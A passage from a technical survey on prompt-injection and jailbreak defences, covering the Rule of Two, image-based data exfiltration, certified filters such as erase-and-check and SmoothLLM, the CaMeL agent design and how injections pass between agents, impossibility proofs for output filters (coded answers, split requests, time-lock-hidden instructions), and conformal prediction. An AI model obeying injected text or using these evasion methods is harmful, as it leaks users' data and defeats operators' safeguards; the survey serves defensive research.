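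Meta published a broader version, the Rule of Two, later that year. It advises developers to give an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. The rule limits what a successful injection can do but does not try to prevent one, unlike designs that separate instructions from data.

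Copilot could send data out through an image in an answer, even though it could not send e-mail on its own. Someone reading a list of its features might have overlooked this form of outside communication. Developers therefore need to check what other software does with a model's answer, including anything it loads automatically.

Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This closes the attacker's route, but Copilot may then miss a customer's e-mail that the employee needs. Reddy and Gujral also recommend giving assistants access to as little data as possible and controlling that access based on the source of each piece of text.

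An agent can follow the Rule of Two and still do harm. For example, an automated ad checker reads untrusted pages and approves or rejects them. It needs no private data, so it has only two of the three abilities, but a single injection could still make it approve a scam.

### Why the records name so few victims

Nasr and colleagues' search attack hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro on 71% to 99% of tasks, depending on the defence. Yet the scans and disclosures described here include no identified victim who lost data or money. This may be because attackers have little incentive, most agents have too few privileges to do much damage, existing defences stop ordinary attackers, or successful attacks go unreported.

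Part of the gap comes from the quality of the attacks. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). The tasks differed from those of Nasr and colleagues, but the rates are so far apart that a copied phrase and an optimised injection must be very different threats. The researchers tested the models without product filters, so ordinary injections mostly fail even without that protection.

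Across all 13 models, the injections worked in 3.9% of runs when software had reduced the page to plain text, but in 1.1% when the model received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. Plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Keeping those signs is a simple precaution for developers, but it has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

The scans also suggest that few people have made a serious attempt through public web pages, since only 13 of the 15,387 injections sought data. Google says the attacks lacked sophistication because injections used to seem exotic and difficult, and a hijacked system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects more sophisticated attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported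 in August that criminals were already developing tools for injection attacks. But public pages are weak evidence about targeted attacks, because a criminal who wants one company's files has more reason to e-mail that company than to plant text on a website and wait.

The effect of limited privileges is harder to judge. An agent that can only summarise cannot carry out an order to pay $5,000. Khodayari and colleagues measured what models wrote, not what an agent would have done next, and none of the scans recorded which agents visited the pages or what access they had. The data therefore cannot distinguish injections that agents ignored from those they tried to follow but could not carry out.

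Few thefts through the crude injections found by the scans probably go unreported, because few of these injections are designed to steal data and models rarely follow them. Many more thefts through targeted attacks could go unreported. EchoLeak would have left the victim with a broken image, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace on the victim's computer. A provider's statement that it has no evidence of exploitation can rule out only attacks that would have appeared in the logs it kept and searched.

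The public evidence does not show whether skilled attackers rarely target agents or their attacks go unnoticed. Providers could help by searching their logs for known attacks and publishing how many they find and how many succeeded. Researchers could also give agents decoy mailboxes containing fake secrets and count the attempts to steal those secrets.

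## What can be proved about a defence

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated class can succeed, or can succeed more often than a stated rate, if the proof's assumptions hold. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some filters and agent designs, and have also proved that certain filters cannot exist.

### Checking shortened prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker leaves a harmful request intact and adds at most d tokens after it, as in the suffix attacks of Zou and colleagues. It also assumes that the defender has a filter that flags the harmful request when it appears alone.

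Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

To prove this, let P be the request and S a suffix of s tokens, where s is at most d. Erase-and-check tries every number of removals from 0 to d, so one of its checks removes exactly S and leaves P. The filter flags P by assumption, so the system rejects P + S.

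The argument does not depend on the content of S, so it holds for every suffix of up to d tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to test one by one.

If a filter gives different answers on different runs, the same reasoning shows that the chance of rejecting P + S is at least the chance that the filter flags P. Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify their method without running any attacks, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests, so erase-and-check catches at least 92% of them on average, whatever suffix the attacker adds within the limit. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they fine-tuned, flagged all 120 of its test requests. Used without erase-and-check, it missed every request when attackers added optimised suffixes of only 12 tokens.

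The price of the certificate is more computation and more false alarms. With d = 20, each prompt needs 21 checks. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.995^21 ≈ 10%.

With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, Kumar and colleagues measured a false positive rate of only about 3%. The rate stays low partly because errors on nearly identical texts tend to coincide. The test was also easy, because the harmless prompts averaged about 15 tokens, and removing 20 tokens from a prompt that short leaves nothing to flag. Longer messages would give the filter more fragments to misclassify. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen program looks more harmful without its last words.

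The number of checks rises quickly for wider classes of attack. A 100-token prompt needs about 1,800 checks if the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in it, and 166,751 if the attacker may scatter three tokens through it. Even with the small DistilBERT filter, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts, which caught over 90% of optimised suffixes. This version has no certificate, because P may be among the shortened prompts it skips.

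An attacker can escape the certificate by using 21 tokens, or by rewording the request so that P no longer appears in the prompt. Attacks in ordinary prose, such as PAIR and Crescendo, usually reword the request in this way.

### Random changes and a majority vote

The certificate for the SmoothLLM defence (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak still works if fewer than k characters of the suffix change and always fails if k or more change.

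SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a random q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. A tie counts as harmless.

Let r be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. Under the assumption, r is a matter of counting. In one of Robey and colleagues' examples, the average prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% changes 16 characters, and on average about nine of these fall in the suffix. If k is 5, almost every copy breaks the attack. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies, which has probability

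Σ C(N, t) · r^t · (1 − r)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 10 copies and r = 0.8, this is 99.4%. But with r = 0.4 it is only 37%, and doubling the number of copies lowers it to 24%. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common, so the guarantee is worth little unless r is well above one half.

In experiments, SmoothLLM with more than six copies cut the success rate of optimised suffixes to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Suffixes optimised against a simplified version of the defence did no better. But these suffixes came from a gradient attack, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on text, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust. The defence also makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday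 physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The certificate does not cover rephrasing attacks because they contain no fragile string. A model can usually read a sentence with a few typing errors, so there is no small number of character changes, k, that is sure to stop a jailbreak written in ordinary prose. SmoothLLM still halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 in experiments, but no proof guarantees that reduction. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning, which is a more natural way to disrupt such prompts.

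Instability is a doubtful assumption even for nonsense suffixes, since a real attack may occasionally still work after k changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) therefore allows a small probability ε that the attack still works, and uses data on real attacks to set the bounds. A value of ε that fits known attacks may be too low for a new one, so the guarantee has the same weakness as a static test. The analysis also covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

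The certificate for erase-and-check depends on how its filter treats requests without an adversarial suffix, which the defender can measure. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that random changes will disable the suffix. But the attacker chooses the suffix, and an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM has reason to look for one that survives those changes.

### Agents that plan before they read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection. Its protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the software correctly recording where each piece of data came from, and the developer having written the right permission rules. It does not require a model to recognise injections.

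*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but never outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to Julie. An attacker has added an instruction to the notes for AI systems to send the notes to an outside address.

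1. The privileged model turns the request into a short Python program, which fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It stores the notes with a label that records where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes, including the attacker's line, and writes a summary. It has no way to send anything. The summary inherits the label of the notes.
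4. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter checks a rule, such as that the recipient must be allowed to read everything the message draws on. Julie is allowed to, so the e-mail goes out.

The program specified one e-mail to one person before any model read the notes, so the attacker's line cannot add a second e-mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Outside data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot create new steps. The property holds even if the injection completely fools the quarantined model, whereas most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depended on a model resisting or detecting the injection.

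The permission rules matter when outside text supplies a detail of the plan. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to the address given in the notes, an attacker can change that address without changing the program. A rule against sending company notes to outsiders would block the e-mail, but only if the developer thought to write it. *SPA* (2026) notes that the guarantees of rule-based designs in general depend on correct and complete rules for every tool. The interpreter can also be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to prove how information moves through a program, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

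CaMeL does not stop false content. The attacker's line could make the quarantined model write that a supplier has a new bank account, and Julie would receive this in an e-mail from a colleague. The program would have run as planned without breaking a rule. CaMeL also offers no protection against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request.

The design makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest e-mail from a manager says, the privileged model cannot write the program without reading the e-mail. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on several small or inexpensive models. With either defence, attacks succeeded on at most 6.4% of tasks, compared with up to 50.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. The defended agents completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the defence,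 while undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63%.

### When secure agents work together

Many companies now divide work among several agents, with one giving instructions to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL.

They built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack, a workplace chat service. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applications and summarised them. The database contained an injection, but neither agent changed its plan, because their privileged models never saw the stored text. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its instruction to a messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the injection and wrote a program that also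 e-mailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The proof for a single agent remains correct, but it assumes that the request is trustworthy. That assumption was false for the messaging agent, because its "user" was another agent passing on outside text. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

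On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The demonstration matters more than the low 0.2% average, because it shows an attacker what to target. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. The experiments used no permission rules, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

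Information can also leak through an agent's choice of actions. If a program e-mails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget by receiving the e-mail, even if the text never mentions it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the secrecy guarantee of FIDES, another design that labels data, ignores leaks of this kind. The paper proves a stronger property, noninterference, for every agent written in its small programming language. Noninterference means, roughly, that changing the secret data cannot change anything an unauthorised person observes.

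### A proof that output filters must fail

Other researchers have tried to prove that no filter can work. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges a model's output by its meaning. They assume that:

- if a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode;
- the model can apply any code that the user describes;
- the filter does not know which codes the user can decode.

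They conclude that the filter must allow everything or nothing. If it allows some texts and forbids others, then for any allowed text there is a code that turns a forbidden text into it. The user may have asked the model to use that code, so the allowed text could be an encoding of the forbidden one, and the filter has to block it. This applies to every allowed text, so the filter ends up allowing nothing.

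The logic is sound, but the assumptions describe real systems poorly. Someone could write a code that turns a particular dangerous recipe into a remark about the weather, but they would have to know the recipe already. An attacker who wants to learn something new needs a general code, such as encryption, whose output usually looks like gibberish. A provider can block gibberish, although this also blocks some legitimate uses. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would usually have to rely on general codes.

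Models also make more mistakes when they work in coded language, as Claude Opus 4 did when attackers had it answer that way. The assumption is more realistic for a model that can run programs, since it can use one to encode a long answer without errors.

A filter that reads the prompt as well as the output may detect the request to use a code. But Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can judge every prompt correctly. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also refuse any program it can't analyse, but it will then refuse some harmless ones.

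Glukhov and colleagues' most practical argument needs no theorem. A user can ask for the harmless parts of a harmful program in separate chats and put them together afterwards. A filter that judges each chat separately would find nothing harmful to block. The attacker must know how the parts fit together, so this helps a skilled person more than a novice. The researchers recommend access controls and monitoring of users, which do not depend on judging one text at a time.

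### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a limit on filters that read only the prompt. They assume that:

- the filter runs much faster than the model it protects and cannot see the model's weights;
- harmless prompts are varied enough to hide information in;
- time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even on many computers at once.

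A standard puzzle of this kind uses two secret prime numbers, p and q. The solver receives their product n, a number r and a number t, and has to square r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n after each squaring. The result is r^(2^t) modulo n. The creator can compute it faster because knowing p and q lets them replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

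Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the solver has to do far more work than the creator.

In the proof, an attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random digits. Software that generates text from a language model uses random digits to pick each token. The attacker supplies the disguised digits instead and gets an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model reverses the process to recover the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden instruction. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

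The assumption about speed fits current practice. Providers want filters that add little delay or cost, and Anthropic's latest detectors use far less computation than the model they protect. No one has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, but cryptographers routinely make the kind of assumption their existence depends on.

The unrealistic part of the theorem is its target model. The theorem is that some model exists for which every fast filter fails, and the proof constructs one designed to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore stronger than the theorem, which does not show that any particular chatbot has such a hole.

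*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, adds small experiments in which simple encodings generally helped jailbreak prompts get past two openly available filters. These results support the broader idea that a weak filter can miss what a stronger model can decode. But simple encodings are not time-lock puzzles, and a developer can train a filter to recognise them.

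Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes that neither the filter nor the model can work out the harm in the time available. Their example is a long business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. The assumption may be reasonable for harms that appear only after years, but not for instructions that an expert would recognise as dangerous on reading them.

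Whether one contrived model matters depends on who runs the filter. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body's filter has to work on any model, whatever its internals, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They conclude that auditors should have access to models' weights. Their argument is good against a regulator relying on a universal external filter, but much weaker against a developer protecting its own model. Anthropic's linear probe, for example, uses the model's activations, so the theorem does not apply to it. Nobody has proved that such a probe must fail, or that it will work.

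## The coverage theorem of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a prediction set, which can be a set of answers or an interval of values. A proof gives a lower bound on the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true answer. The user chooses the target coverage, 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. The proof is about ordinary mistakes, whereas the proofs about filters and agents limit what an attacker can achieve.

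Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out its theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The proof of its coverage guarantee makes no assumptions about how the model works.

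### From a model to a set of answers

Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, use the example of a model that reads a clinical report and names a disease. Suppose the model gives each possible disease a probability, and a hospital has 99 reports with known diagnoses that it kept out of the model's training. These reports are the calibration set. The procedure has four steps:

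1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits what the model predicts. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Compute the score of the true diagnosis for each of the n calibration reports.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
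4. For a new report, output every disease whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8. If the model gives a new report a 55% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis, 15% of asthma and 5% of flu, the scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The prediction set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

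The same steps work when the answer is a number. The score is then usually the size of the model's error, and the prediction set is an interval around the model's prediction. If a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and the 90th smallest calibration error is 5 points, the interval runs from 7 to 17.

### Why the true answer is usually in the set

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. So are cards drawn from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent, since drawing an ace makes another ace less likely. Successive values in a time series are usually not exchangeable, because their order carries information.

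Let S₁ to Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the unknown score of the true answer in the new case. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score.

Suppose there are no ties, and rank all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest. Because the cases are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank is k or lower. The coverage is therefore

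k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1).

Rounding k up adds at least 0 and less than 1, so coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 90/100. With 100 cases, k is 91 and coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The "+ 1" matters most for small calibration sets. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rule uses the largest of the 10 scores. The new score has 11 possible ranks, so coverage is at least 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", the rule would use the ninth smallest score, which covers 90% of the calibration cases but guarantees only 9/11, or 82%, for the new case. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n, and the only way to guarantee 90% coverage is to output every possible answer.

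Ties cannot reduce coverage below 1 − α, but they can raise it above the upper bound. If every answer gets the same score, for example, the set contains all the answers and coverage is 100%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the upper bound holds again if we add to it the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score.

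The ranking argument requires the score to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration cases. A model usually makes smaller errors on the cases it was trained on, so using them for calibration would set the threshold too low. A subtler mistake is to compare two models on the calibration set, keep the better one, and then use the same cases to set its threshold. The choice favours whichever model happened to do well on those cases, so the guarantee no longer holds. Full conformal prediction, the original version, avoids setting cases aside, but in general it refits the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is not feasible with a large language model.

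### A useless model gets coverage too

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. Suppose a model ignores the report and assigns random probabilities to 100 diseases. The true disease's score then has the same distribution as any other disease's, so if the true disease has a 90% chance of falling under the threshold, so does each of the others. The set has the promised coverage, but it contains about 90 diseases on average, so a doctor learns almost nothing from it.

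A reported coverage of 90% therefore doesn't show that a model is useful, so researchers also need to report the size of the sets. Campos and colleagues look for sets that are small, and smaller for easy cases than for hard ones. An average size can hide this difference. Sets averaging ten diseases might contain ten every time, or one disease for 90% of patients and 91 for the rest. The second pattern is much more useful because it separates the patients whose diagnosis is nearly settled from those who need more tests.

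A small set can also mean that the model is uncertain. If the threshold is 0.4, a disease needs a probability of at least 60% to enter the set. If the model's best guess for a report has a probability of only 50%, the set is empty and misses the true diagnosis. This can happen even with an accurate model, because it can reach 90% coverage overall without covering its uncertain cases.

The choice of score also affects the size of the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in using the method, because any score gives coverage but a bad one can give uninformative sets. Free text needs its own scores, since nobody can list every possible answer.

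### What one calibration set delivers

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, and if its 99 reports happen to be unusually easy, the threshold will be too low for all later patients.

For independent cases from the same source and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage that different calibration sets produce. Only the order of the scores matters, so one can replace them with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of a set with 99 cases is then the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90%, and its standard deviation is

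√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)) = √(0.09 / 101) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Under this distribution, 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Campos and colleagues consider around 1,000 cases a reasonable number for most purposes.

A user who wants more assurance can choose a higher threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to guarantee a minimum coverage for all but a small share of calibration sets. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. However, the prediction sets are larger, since average coverage rises to 95%.

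This assurance applies to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score with which, at α = 0.1, nearly 10% of large training sets give zero coverage on new cases. The guarantee of 90% average coverage still holds because the other training sets make up for the shortfall. The score is deliberately strange, and they expect ordinary scores to do better.

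Chance also affects any test of the method. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the distribution of the coverage observed on a limited number of new cases. If no scores are tied, this distribution depends only on α and the numbers of calibration and test cases. With a 90% target, 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, its standard deviation is about 4 points, so observing 86% coverage is not good evidence that anything is wrong.

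The 90% guarantee also applies to only one new case at a time. For ten independent patients, the textbook's lower bound on the probability that all ten sets contain the true diagnosis is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the actual probability approaches this figure as the calibration set grows.

### Easy cases can hide hard ones

Even with a huge calibration set, the theorem promises only marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the true answer for 95% of easy cases, which are nine tenths of the total, and for 45% of hard cases, which are the other tenth. The average is

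0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The method still meets its coverage guarantee, even though its sets exclude the correct answer in more than half of the hard cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could have 95% coverage across all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

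Coverage can easily be uneven. If the score is the size of the model's error, every interval has the same width, which is too wide where outcomes are predictable and too narrow where they vary a lot. Dividing each error by an estimate of the outcome's variability makes the intervals wider for difficult cases. This often makes coverage more even, but how much it helps depends on how accurate the estimate is.

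Average coverage also depends on the mix of cases. If hard cases became half of the total, coverage in the example would fall to 70%. The new cases would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the theorem would not apply. Weighting the calibration cases can correct for some such changes.

### Why no method can cover every case equally

Conditional coverage is coverage for a particular kind of case, and its strictest form is coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible input. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that if the inputs are continuous measurements that never repeat exactly, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. For a numerical answer, any method with this guarantee must give an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α.

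The proof considers a method that claims 90% coverage for every input and uses data from 1,000 patients. For any exact combination of measurements x and any outcome y, however absurd, the proof compares two possible patient populations. In the first, no patient in the data has exactly the measurements x. The second is the same except that one patient in a million has exactly these measurements, and the outcome for such patients is always y.

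In the altered world, the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time, because y is the true outcome there. But with probability 0.999999^1,000, or about 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 patients from that world contains no special patients. The data then look just like data from the ordinary world, so the method must also include y at least 89.9% of the time there. Making the special patients even rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%.

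The outcome y was arbitrary, so the method must include every possible outcome with probability at least 90%. It can do no better than a method that ignores the data and outputs the full set of possible outcomes 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. This holds even for well-behaved data, because the guarantee must also hold in the altered world. For a question with four possible answers, Vovk's version of the result implies that the sets contain at least 3.6 answers on average.

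The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because text is not continuous. But almost every long prompt is new, so a method still has just as few repeated cases to use. Researchers can get around the theorem by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and the results that Barber and colleagues mention hold only as the amount of data grows without limit.

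Barber and colleagues studied a weaker goal, in which coverage must hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One simple method is to raise the overall target to 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all cases can then be misses, and even if they all fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. The intervals would usually be extremely wide. The researchers proved that no method can make them substantially shorter on average without assumptions about the data, because the requirement includes groups that nobody would think to define.

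### Guarantees for chosen groups

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each group if the user defines the groups in advance. The method computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases and applies it to new cases in that group. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the ranking proof applies unchanged. In the example with easy and hard cases, both groups would get at least 90% coverage, and the hard cases would get larger sets.

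The groups can also depend on the true answer. Vovk uses the example of spam detection, where treating a genuine message as spam usually does more harm than letting spam through. Setting separate thresholds for spam and genuine messages allows a lower error rate for genuine ones. Since the type of a new message is unknown, the method tests both possible answers, "spam" against the spam threshold and "genuine" against the genuine threshold.

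Separate thresholds leave fewer calibration cases for each group. Dividing 1,000 cases among 20 equal groups leaves 50 in each, and the standard deviation of a group's coverage rises from about 1 percentage point to about 4. If the target is 90%, groups with fewer than nine calibration cases get prediction sets containing every possible answer. The guarantee also covers only the chosen groups, so separate thresholds for men and women do not guarantee coverage for young patients.

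Simple sorting also requires each case to belong to exactly one group, while a patient can be young, female and diabetic. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition from recent work:

E[h(X) · (1{Y is in the set} − (1 − α))] = 0.

X is the input, Y is the true answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the function h, and so has to decide which differences between cases matter. If h is 1 for young patients and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires coverage of exactly 1 − α among young patients. Other choices of h can describe overlapping groups or give some patients more weight than others.

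### Bounding a loss instead of a miss

Coverage counts every miss equally, which makes little sense for some tasks. If a program marks the pixels of a medical image that show a tumour, missing one pixel is much less serious than missing the whole tumour, but both count as failures to cover the true answer.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the probability of a miss with an average loss. The user defines a loss with a maximum value B. For example, the loss could be the share of tumour pixels that a program leaves out, in which case B = 1. The program also needs a setting λ that makes it more cautious when raised. In this example, the program marks more pixels as λ increases, so the loss never rises.

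If R(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the new case has the largest possible loss. With 99 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, at most nine calibration cases can be misses. The threshold is then again the 90th smallest score, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

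The proof starts with a hypothetical in which the new case's loss is known at every setting. We could then choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at that λ would equal the expected average, so it would also be at most α. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the method uses the largest possible loss in its place, which gives a λ at least as high. Since a higher λ never increases the loss, the new case's expected loss is still at most α.

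Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. In a question-answering test, the loss was 1 minus the highest word overlap between any answer in the set and any accepted answer. With a limit of 0.3, the average loss was 0.2996.

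These results show that the method comes close to its limit without being overly cautious. They do not show that exchangeability would hold in a new hospital, because randomly dividing one data set makes the assumption true by design. The bound is still an average, so a 10% limit would allow a program either to find 90% of the pixels in every polyp or to find every pixel in nine polyps and none in the tenth.

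Some useful losses can rise as a system becomes more cautious. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the user wants to limit the error rate among the questions it answers. If one of ten answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. The original method can fail badly for such losses. Replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but it can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower loss curve. For that version, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved a guarantee only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity.

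Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes another approach, based on how much the chosen threshold moves when one case leaves the data. Let K be the largest such move, counted in places on the list of cases sorted by confidence. The expected loss can then exceed its limit by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and an average K of 5, this is 0.9 percentage points. Dividing it by the share of questions that the model answers converts it to an error rate among answered questions. (The paper's statement of the result omits this division, but its definition of the loss requires it.) If the model answers half of the questions, the guaranteed limit on its error rate is 11.8% instead of 10%.

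The threshold is usually stable when the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If a model is wrong 35% of the time at every level of confidence, no threshold will lower its error rate to 25%, so the method can meet that target only by having the model answer almost no questions.

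## How well uncertainty scores predict a model's errors

Conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee with any score, but its prediction sets are small only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. For language models, researchers take scores from four main sources: token probabilities, the confidence a model states in words, agreement between repeated answers, and the model's internal activations.

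### Calibration and ranking

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right. A common version sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and computes

Σ (n_g / N) · |confidence_g − accuracy_g|,

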